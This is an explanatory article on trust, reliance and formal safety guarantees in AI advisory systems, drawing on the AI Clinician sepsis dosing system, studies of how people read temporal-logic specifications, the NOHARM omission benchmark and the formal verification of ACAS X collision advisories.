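# Trust in AI advisory systems that are guaranteed never to recommend unsafe actions

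## What is promised, and what trust and reliance mean

An AI advisory system recommends an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. Some makers guarantee that their system will never recommend an action that breaks a stated safety rule, which is a stronger claim than that its advice is usually good. Software verification and statistics can support such a guarantee. Psychologists study what people do with the advice, and their research has mostly been separate from the work on guarantees.

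The AI Clinician, a dosing system for intensive care, suggests how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions tend to lead to good outcomes (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The doctor sees the suggested doses and decides what to prescribe. For illustration, this section adds an invented promise that the system will never recommend more than 250 millilitres of fluid an hour for a patient whose record lists heart failure.

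A rule like that is a safety constraint, a stated condition that no recommended action may break. A specification states the constraints precisely enough to check, along with the assumptions they rest on. A guarantee is a claim, backed by proof or statistics, that the recommendations meet the specification as long as the assumptions hold. In the example, one assumption is that the record is right about the patient's heart.

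### Three claims that sound alike

A doctor who hears that the system is "guaranteed safe" could take the phrase in three ways.

The narrowest promise is that the system never recommends a listed unsafe action. This is a claim about the system's output, so an engineer can check it without involving a patient. It is also fairly easy to satisfy, since a system that recommended no fluid for any patient would satisfy it.

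A stronger claim is that following the advice is safe. A rate of 200 millilitres an hour is under the ceiling but may still harm a patient whose kidneys have failed, and nobody put that harm on the list. A dose that suited the patient at noon may also be wrong for her by three. To prove that following the advice is safe, an engineer needs a trustworthy model of what happens after the person acts. Such models exist for two aircraft on converging courses, so collision warnings for pilots are well suited to proof. Sepsis is harder to model, and Nagendran and colleagues describe it as a field in which practice varies widely and no treatment is clearly best.

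The claim people care about most is that a person is safe, such as a pilot who uses the system or the patient of a doctor who uses it. This depends on everything above and on what the user decides. A doctor can reject a recommended dose of 200 and prescribe 400. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials and kept their original dose in the other 123.

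Restrictions on advice can also change a person's care in ways unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long field experiment that randomised physicians into two groups and gave chatbot access only to the patients of one group. The chatbot's advice leaned away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, as might be expected if its developers feared lawsuits, and patients' care shifted in the same directions. There was no sign of worse short-term outcomes. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was marginal and may only reflect how people seek care. Commercial guardrails are much looser than a formal guarantee, but a guarantee that rules out some recommendations will also shift the system towards others.

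### Trust that matches capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the usual source for the distinction between trust and reliance. It describes trust as an attitude in which a person expects the system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. The paper connects the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A doctor who trusts a dosing system may be too busy to open it. Another may doubt the system but still follow its advice at four in the morning because she doubts her own judgment more.

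People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for these failures. For systems that only give advice, researchers now use "over-reliance" for following advice that one should have rejected, and "under-reliance" for rejecting advice that one should have followed.

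Lee and See want trust to match a system's capability, and they describe three properties of that match. Calibration is the overall fit between trust and capability. Trust above the system's capability leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function of the system at the right moment.

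A guarantee makes specificity unusually important because it covers only part of what the system does. The 250-millilitre ceiling deserves almost complete trust, provided the record is right, but the choice of 200 over 120 millilitres deserves only as much trust as the system's past performance has earned. If a doctor trusts the whole product equally, that trust will be too low for the ceiling or too high for the choice beneath it.

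Lee and See also distinguish three bases of trust: what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). A mathematical proof is evidence about process, but very few doctors could read one, so most would have to take it on authority. People often trust engineers in this way. Lee and See note that this trust depends less on any individual engineer's ability than on the education and regulation behind the job. If a certificate on a dosing system leads doctors to trust it, it presumably does so in much the same way.

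### Hard and soft assurances

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) distinguish hard from soft assurances in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of the ways autonomous systems can influence trust. Hard assurances are structured evidence, used for certification, that a system functions according to its design specification. Users often cannot understand this evidence, and it rarely changes anyone's trust while the system is running. Soft assurances are properties or behaviours of the system that are meant to affect a user's trust and the actions that result from it.

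Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, an earlier version of the survey, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle trying to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. Its human operator doesn't know how it plans its route. The vehicle can display the probability that a plan will succeed, or warn that the mission is going badly. Either message may raise or lower the operator's trust, and sometimes the aim is to lower it. Israelsen adds that no assurance can force the operator to act in a particular way.

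In the hospital example, a proof that the software respects the ceiling is a hard assurance, and a line on the screen about the ceiling is a soft one. A sound proof doesn't ensure that the line is accurate. The screen may read "guaranteed safe", which overstates what was proved.

Some newer proposals sit between the two. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, construct a "reliance certificate" for a single recommendation from a large language model, for use when the right answer can't be looked up. Their procedure asks the model the same question repeatedly, then reorders or rewords the options, then adds detail to the situation, then moves to a broader or related one. The recommendation is graded from no warrant to strong warrant, depending on how far through this sequence it holds up. In a test on questions that experts had sorted in advance, the average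 grade stayed the same or rose with each higher expert category for all six models. The grade measures how widely a recommendation holds up, not whether it is safe. A reader who took "strong warrant" to mean "harmless" would make the same mistake as the doctor who takes a limit on fluid as a promise about the patient.

### Measuring what people do with advice

For numerical advice the standard measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's figure, and then gives a final answer:

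weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it fully. If a doctor plans to give 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 200, and prescribes 160, the weight is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.6.

People usually move less than that. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The description was the only unique predictor, and age, gender and culture made no difference. This matters here because "guaranteed" is a description of an adviser. Doctors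 may be readier to move than the typical participant. In Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou's *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022), general practitioners gave a cancer risk calculator about the same weight as their own judgement.

An average score can conceal very different habits, because someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it 30% of the time also scores 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having 89 people judge proportions of coloured pixels with a machine's help, over enough trials to study each person separately. The most common habit was to average their own judgement with the machine's. This is slightly uncomfortable for a guaranteed adviser, because a doctor who averages ends up at a dose the system never recommended. If the only constraint is a ceiling,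 160 is fine whenever 100 and 200 are, but if the specification links fluid to the vasopressor dose, a proof that covers 200 may not cover 160.

The fraction is also unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate, because a small revision then produces a very large ratio, so researchers trim the data. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, dropped cases where the gap was under five units and clipped every ratio to between 0 and 1. This is sensible for forecasts, but for doses it would hide the worst case. A doctor who starts at 100, is advised 200 and prescribes 260 has exceeded the ceiling with a weight of 1.6, but the trimmed data would show a weight of 1, which means perfect agreement with the advice.

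Most importantly, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice should have been followed. Measuring that requires cases with known answers. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, distinguishes four outcomes, based on whether the advice is correct and whether the user accepts it. More informative studies also record people's initial answers, so they can measure how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right rejected incorrect advice. Among 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), these rates were 64.3% and 64.6%. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* usually rejected incorrect advice (85.6%) but rarely switched to correct advice (10.0%).

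Whether a person relied too much on an AI can depend on whether we judge the outcome or the strategy. Passi and colleagues cite an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion it errs, that is over-reliance judged by the outcome, but not judged by the strategy. Judging by strategy seems better, and it also explains the purpose of a guarantee, which is to give the user a reason, before the outcome is known, to stop worrying about one particular kind of harm.

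### Why questionnaires cannot stand in for behaviour

People's stated trust in a system predicts their behaviour poorly, so asking them about trust is not enough, even though it would be much easier than also measuring what they do.

The clearest case of a gap between trust ratings and decisions is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). In this study, 68 health workers, mostly nurses, each saw 21 fictional patients with an AI recommendation for each patient, 11 of which were wrong. They rated their trust in each recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 of a point lower than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones, exactly half. This was a small online pilot with an adviser far worse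 than anyone would deploy, so the 50% acceptance rate should not be generalized to deployed systems.

Nagendran and colleagues found a similar mismatch between attitudes and reliance among 86 intensive care doctors shown suggestions from the AI Clinician. The doctors' prior enthusiasm for AI was not significantly associated with how closely their doses matched its suggestions, and how useful they rated its explanations did not correlate with whether they followed the explained advice. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because it was available late at night.

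Correlations between trust and reliance across larger groups are modest and sometimes odd. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, but the reported correlations within individual conditions were negative. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found no significant correlation between trust and reliance in participants' overall decisions, but people with more trust over-relied more on the part of the task that involved identifying sources of carbohydrate.

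Questionnaires are part of the problem. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used one on 1,485 people and found that it measures two things, trust and distrust, where its creators intended one. Better questionnaires are appearing, such as the one Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) built specifically for AI health advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which tracks reliance more closely than the general scales do. But even a perfect questionnaire would measure an attitude, not behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed point to an older experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a matching change in what they did, and they warn designers against tuning for reported trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) sensibly recommends using scales to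 measure trust and observed behaviour to measure reliance, and not reporting one as the other.

Good behavioural evidence is still scarce. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) went through 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices.

### From the promise to the patient

The maker's promise protects the patient only if four steps all succeed: writing the constraint, checking it, telling the user about it, and the user's decision. The ceiling may not account for patients with failed kidneys. The check may cover the model but miss an error in the software that converts its output into a pump setting. A doctor who sees "guaranteed safe" on the screen may stop looking for other problems. Even if the system works as intended, with an accurate label and a sound recommendation of 200, the doctor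 may prescribe 400.

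## Writing down which recommendations are unsafe

Before an engineer can check a safety constraint, somebody has to decide which recommendations count as unsafe. Software can compare a dose with a limit, but it cannot check a rule such as "never recommend a dangerous dose" until a person has chosen the limit.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) listed unsafe recommendations for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They had no agreed standard of sepsis treatment to copy, and no simulator good enough to find the limits without putting patients at risk, so they relied on published research and on expert clinicians, who revised the list over several rounds. The final list has four hazards, which are giving too little or too much of either drug.

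### Four hazards and their thresholds

Two measurements, both in millimetres of mercury, recur in the list. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which doctors use as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patients it applies to | Unsafe dose | Doubts the researchers record | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
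|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and 20 ml of fluid an hour or less | No clear threshold for low pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram a minute | No clear threshold for high pressure; some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need it high | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
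| Withheld fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | Fluid status is very hard to measure; venous pressure is a poor proxy with no clear threshold | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Excess fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | None of its own, though it also depends on venous pressure | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

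A program can check each row against a patient's record without any medical judgment, but choosing the thresholds did require it, and the researchers are open about how uncertain those thresholds are. Because there is no agreed cut-off for blood pressure, they compared the AI Clinician with human clinicians across a range of cut-offs. The system made fewer unsafe choices on three of the hazards, but the difference on withheld fluid was not statistically significant.

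The last column is a reason to doubt the rules as well as the doctors. Clinicians broke the rule on untreated low blood pressure in more than half of the cases where it applied. These patients tended to have less organ failure, so their doctors may have tolerated a low reading because they were otherwise fairly well. Some were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment. After some kinds of bleeding around the brain, doctors raise blood pressure on purpose. An "unsafe" choice in this study is therefore one that matches a row of the table, and Festor and colleagues did not measure whether such choices harmed anyone.

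Small differences in wording also matter. The paper describes the withheld-fluid hazard as a subset of untreated low pressure, but its definitions allow exceptions. A patient who gets a vasopressor and no fluid, or whose pressure is exactly 55, can meet the definition of withheld fluid without meeting that of untreated low pressure. A clinician would hardly notice the difference between "below 55" and "55 or below", but it changes how a program classifies a patient at exactly 55.

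The list is also incomplete. Festor and colleagues mention hazards that they did not formalise, including giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients whose records list congestive heart failure. The invented ceiling of 250 millilitres an hour was meant to prevent a very similar hazard.

### What a penalty in training achieved

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system to avoid the four hazards. The original system learned from a reward that depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. For the new version, the researchers also subtracted 30 points for every decision in the training records that matched a hazard. They arrived at the size of this penalty by trial and error.

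Over 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician selected 20,079 and the retrained "safe" version 18,929, or 1.9%. (The clinicians' figures in the table add up to 22,489. A choice that matched two hazards would count twice there, although a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like a slip.)

The paper's headline figure is that the retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians, but the original system had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 unsafe choices, about 6%. The researchers estimated that the value of the system's policy fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where clinicians scored about 0. They expected some fall because the new score includes the penalties.

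The version trained for safety still made nearly 19,000 recommendations that its own developers had defined as unsafe. The training method will favour an unsafe action despite the penalty if it predicts from the records that the action will earn more than 30 points later. A larger penalty might reduce the count further, but somebody would still have to check what the system had learned. To rule an action out, an engineer has to make it unavailable, for instance with a shield, a component that removes or replaces unsafe recommendations before the doctor sees them. Festor and colleagues' stated goal was to make hazardous decisions less likely, and they call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

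### From a sentence to a formula

The table is precise enough for counting decisions in old records. To prove something about future recommendations, engineers usually need the constraint in a formal language, and for behaviour that unfolds over time they often use temporal logic. In plain English, the rule on untreated low pressure is:

*Whenever arterial pressure is below 55, the system does not recommend zero vasopressor together with 20 millilitres of fluid an hour or less.*

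In temporal logic it becomes:

G (pressure < 55 → not (vasopressor = 0 and fluid ≤ 20))

The G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment. The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". Two other common operators are F, which means that something happens at least once, and U, which means that one thing holds until another happens. Signal temporal logic adds time limits, so G with the interval [0, 300] covers the next 300 seconds.

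One wrong letter can ruin a constraint. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give the example of a requirement that a projector room's blackout blind stay closed for five minutes. A small language model translated it with F in place of G, so the resulting formula is true if the blind is closed for even an instant.

A missing letter can do as much damage. Without the G at the front, the blood pressure formula applies only to the first moment of the patient's stay. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out an "always" was the most common mistake people made when they turned English into temporal logic. They surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. In two groups of students, 47% of the formulas were wrong, and among the researchers 28% were. When they translated formulas into English instead, the error rates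 were 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. Whoever specifies a system has to do the harder task of writing the formulas, and verification software will check whatever formula it receives, even if it is wrong.

### Whether people can spot a bad specification

A hospital might hope to catch such mistakes by having someone review the formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems), and showed them positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan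 that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

Average accuracy over 30 cases was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score about 33%. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the opposite was true for specifications that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Approving an invalid specification is the worse mistake for a safety guarantee, because the approved rule still permits the harm.

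Replacing the symbols with indented English text or a decision tree did not improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English text to the symbols. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

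In *STL*, a follow-up with almost the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to think harder. Some of their 55 participants had to draw example routes before answering, either three winning routes to approve a specification or one losing route to reject it. They took nearly twice as long as people who drew nothing but were not significantly more accurate, scoring 66% or 67%, depending on whether the software checked their routes, against 62%. The overall accuracy of 65% is not much better than the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers. The tendency to approve bad specifications did not clearly reappear, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the task is difficult in general.

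One participant found a good method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could similarly help reviewers by showing them behaviour that only just meets the specification. For the AI Clinician, this might be a recommendation to give no treatment to a patient with an arterial pressure of 56, which the rule on untreated low pressure allows. A doctor may be much better at judging that case than at judging the formula.

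These were mostly beginners playing a game for small payments, and a hospital would presumably employ people with more training. But experienced people have trouble too. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are short conditions that a program's output must satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The mistakes in an assertion can be subtle. In the paper's opening example, an assertion meant to detect two numbers that are close together wrongly ignores pairs of equal numbers.

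A proof may not expose this kind of error. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of 300 reference problems for testing software that writes formal specifications. The review and a separate attempt at proof turned up errors in 22 of them. The specification was at fault in 14 of those, and for nine of the 14 there was already a completed proof that a piece of test code agreed with the specification, though both were wrong.

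### Reading the rule back to its author

Some later work avoids showing people the formula. Ye and Yin use a language model to translate a requirement into signal temporal logic and then back into ordinary English. The person who wrote the requirement reads the English version and either accepts it or says what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In the blackout blind example, the English version required the blind to be closed "at some point" in the next 300 seconds. The user replied that it had to stay closed throughout, and the next formula was right.

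In a test on 500 requirements written by experts, the strongest models got about 89% right on the first attempt and about 99% after feedback, although another language model played the user. With real users, 202 of 280 sessions (72.1%) ended in acceptance. Most failures involved small, weak models, and the four strongest models had acceptance rates between 92.5% and 100%. Experts audited 634 specifications that the full system had accepted and found five that were wrong.

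This looks much better than the results of Siu and colleagues, whose English versions didn't help anyone, but the tasks were different. Ye and Yin asked whether a sentence matched what the user meant. Siu and colleagues asked whether a rule was enough to secure an outcome, which requires the reader to think through everything the rule permits. A doctor could confirm that the rule on untreated low pressure says what she intended and still not notice which patients it leaves out. Ye and Yin also point out that a user's acceptance doesn't prove that the formula matches the intention.

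The English version also has to be accurate. In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit. With poor explanations, programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) proposes pairing a written explanation with software that draws the formula as a timeline. The timeline would at least give the reader a view of the formula that doesn't depend on a language model's wording.

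### The harm of leaving something out

Even a flawless list of banned recommendations covers only errors of commission, where the adviser recommends something harmful, and not errors of omission, where it fails to recommend something the person needs. For a simple urinary infection, suggesting opioids for the pain would be an error of commission, and leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission.

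In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that counts errors of both omission and commission, and they updated it in July 2026. It has 100 cases based on questions doctors had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the action is debatable. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

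The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

A perfect ban on harmful recommendations would remove fewer than 20 of every 100 severe errors across these systems. The worst system made severe errors in 24.6% of cases. As a rough estimate, assuming one severe error in each of those cases, the ban would lower that figure to 19.7% at best. The true figure would probably be higher, because omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker systems. A ban could even add omissions if it deleted the wrong antibiotic without replacing it.

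The benchmark treats each answer as a complete plan that someone follows exactly, so these percentages are not rates of real injuries. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange unprompted. Still, omissions are hard for a doctor to catch because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one.

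### Why silence passes the test

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that does nothing in every case. It would satisfy a perfect ban on unsafe recommendations, but it had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe the standard distinction in temporal logic between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A ban on harmful recommendations is a safety property because it requires that the system never makes one, so a system that always stays silent satisfies it.

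The remedy is to add duties to the specification. A usable duty needs a deadline, because a system told to "eventually recommend treatment" could always comply later, however long a patient has waited. A hypothetical duty would require the system to recommend treatment or call a doctor within ten minutes whenever arterial pressure falls below 55. It includes calling a doctor because the bans may rule out every treatment the system could offer.

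Two of the hazards for the AI Clinician, untreated low pressure and withheld fluid, are already duties of this kind, written as bans on giving too little. This works because the system chooses from 25 combinations of doses, including "none". But if the system shows nothing, it breaks neither rule unless the specification counts a blank screen as a dose of zero. General medical advice has no such short list of options. Engineers would have to know what each patient needs before they could require the system to recommend it, and physicians had to rate 4,249 possible actions for the 100 cases in NOHARM alone.

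## Proving in advance that advice is safe: collision warnings for pilots

Two aircraft on converging courses are much easier to predict than a patient with sepsis. If both fly straight, a few equations give their positions at every later moment, and an engineer can use those equations to prove that a piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart.

The fullest example of such a proof concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration designed as a successor to TCAS, the collision warning system required on large passenger aircraft. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 advisories to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. It can also report "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed.

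Collision warnings are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which occur when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No other aircraft may enter a zone around the pilot's aircraft that is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall. This hazard is defined by two distances, whereas the hazards for the AI Clinician depended on disputed blood pressure thresholds.

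### How the score table is made

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that its designers computed beforehand. They started from a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through someone's choices. The model includes estimates of how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. As Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a near mid-air collision has a large negative score, and issuing an advisory has a small one because alerts disturb pilots. The designers used dynamic programming to calculate the expected score for each possible advisory in each situation, over all the ways the encounter could continue.

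In flight, the software blends the scores of the nearest table entries and issues the advisory with the highest result. It also calculates extra scores to account for things the table leaves out, such as the ground or an ACAS X unit on the other aircraft.

The small penalty for alerts prevents many needless warnings, but because of it the system may also not warn pilots when there is a slight risk of collision. Like the training penalty for the AI Clinician, the scores discourage bad choices without ruling them out.

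### Safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team to find out where the table's advice is provably safe (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The table was too large to verify directly, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of situations in which following it cannot lead to a near mid-air collision, given certain assumptions.

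Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot can comply gently or sharply, but there is a slowest response that still counts as compliance, which is to accelerate upwards at the minimum assumed rate and then climb at exactly 1,500. Let *v* be the aircraft's vertical speed when the advice arrives, *u* the advised speed and *a* the minimum acceleration, with both speeds measured relative to the intruder. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after *t* seconds is:

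- *vt* + *at*²/2 during the acceleration, which lasts (*u* − *v*)/*a* seconds
- *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) after that

Every pilot who complies with advice to climb will be on or above the slowest compliant path. An intruder is therefore in the safe region if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet horizontally from an aircraft on that path or more than 100 feet below that aircraft. For advice to descend, the same reasoning applies with up and down reversed.

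A condition about "every moment" is convenient for a proof but slow for a computer to check. Jeannin and colleagues therefore traced how the corners of the puck sweep along the path and used this to derive inequalities that a program can evaluate in one step. They proved that the inequalities describe the same region as the original condition.

They then proved the safety claim in KeYmaera, theorem-proving software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They modeled an encounter as a loop. ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or picks any new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, both aircraft move, and the loop repeats any number of times. The theorem is that an encounter that starts in a safe region never becomes a near mid-air collision. The proof uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for accelerations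 and distances, so engineers can reuse it with other values and other versions of the table.

Such proofs are getting easier to maintain. Extending the theorem to the fast version of the safe region originally took more than 200 proof steps. Prebet and Platzer (2026) did it in 16 in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, using a method that re-proves only the part of a model that has changed.

### What the theorem assumes

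The theorem holds only under the assumptions below, and each of them excludes something that happens in real flight.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| ACAS X knows the exact position, speed and direction of both aircraft | Sensor noise and errors |
| The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed | Turns, climbs that begin during the encounter, and any reaction to the danger |
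| The pilot's aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed | Avoiding action to the side |
| The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity | Slower or weaker responses |
| For a strengthened advisory, the pilot responds within 3 seconds at a third of gravity or more | The same |
| The pilot keeps following the advice until a new advisory replaces it | Giving up early, or doing the opposite |
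| There is one intruder, with no collision avoidance system of its own | Several intruders, or two pilots who each receive advice |

A strengthened advisory follows an earlier one and instructs the pilot to climb or descend faster. The pilot is already alert by then, so the designers assumed a quicker response. Jeannin and colleagues accepted the restriction to straight flight because most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

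The assumptions about how the pilot will behave matter most for advice to humans, and checking the software cannot make them true. Pilots may also receive conflicting instructions, as happened with TCAS and air traffic control in the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

### A worked climb

In a simplified example, two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet a second. The system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared.

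If the pilot reacts instantly, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 25 feet a second, and it gains about 39 feet in that time. It climbs the remaining 61 feet in roughly another 2.5 seconds. The 100-foot climb therefore takes about 5.6 seconds, during which the two aircraft get around 4,400 feet closer. They must still be 500 feet apart at the end, so the advice has to come when they are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and flies level in the meantime, the aircraft get another 4,000 feet closer, and the minimum distance rises to about 8,900 feet.

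The real model also allows the pilot to accelerate the wrong way during the delay, at up to a third of gravity. A pilot who pushed the nose down for all five seconds would lose about 134 feet and be descending at some 3,200 feet a minute. Accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, the plane would then need nearly ten seconds to reach the advised climb rate and another 15 to get 100 feet above the intruder. To be provably safe even with this pilot, the advice would have to come when the intruder was still about 24,000 feet away.

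That is almost three times the distance for a pilot who merely hesitates. A system that always warned early enough for the worst case would give ordinary pilots many unnecessary warnings.

### Comparing the theorem with the table

The theorem covers any system that keeps to the safe regions, but the ACAS X table came from a separate calculation and might not keep to them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 points on its grid. Each point combines values for the aircraft's horizontal distance and relative motion, their vertical speeds, the height between them and the advice already in force.

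With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or could not have been made safe by any advisory. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside its safe region but a different advisory would have been provably safe.

The researchers report 97.7% as one total for safe points and points that no advice could make safe, so the share that is actually safe is unknown. With no pilot delay, the share of counterexamples was slightly higher, at 2.4%. Since a slower pilot is unlikely to make the advice safer, the delay probably turned some counterexamples into points that no advice could make safe.

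The 2.3% figure also isn't the chance of bad advice in a real encounter, because the grid has more points where the aircraft are at similar heights, and the check didn't weight points by how often aircraft are in those positions. The check left out situations between the points, too. ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points in those situations, so an advisory can score highest in the middle of a grid cell even if it doesn't score highest at any corner.

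### What the counterexamples meant

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while an intruder 1,200 feet higher was descending at the same rate. They would have passed through each other's altitude safely. The table's advice was "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off into the intruder's path and had a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, so the designers started to improve these estimates.

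Other counterexamples involved missing advice. In one, an intruder 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally was descending at 3,000 feet a minute, and the table's output was "clear of conflict". If the pilot began climbing during the next second, even the strongest descent then available would come too late, but immediate advice to descend would have worked.

The check could catch this case because Jeannin and colleagues treated the absence of an advisory as a kind of advice. In their model, "clear of conflict" is safe only if some advisory would still be safe when issued one second later, so a system that never issued an advisory would fail the check.

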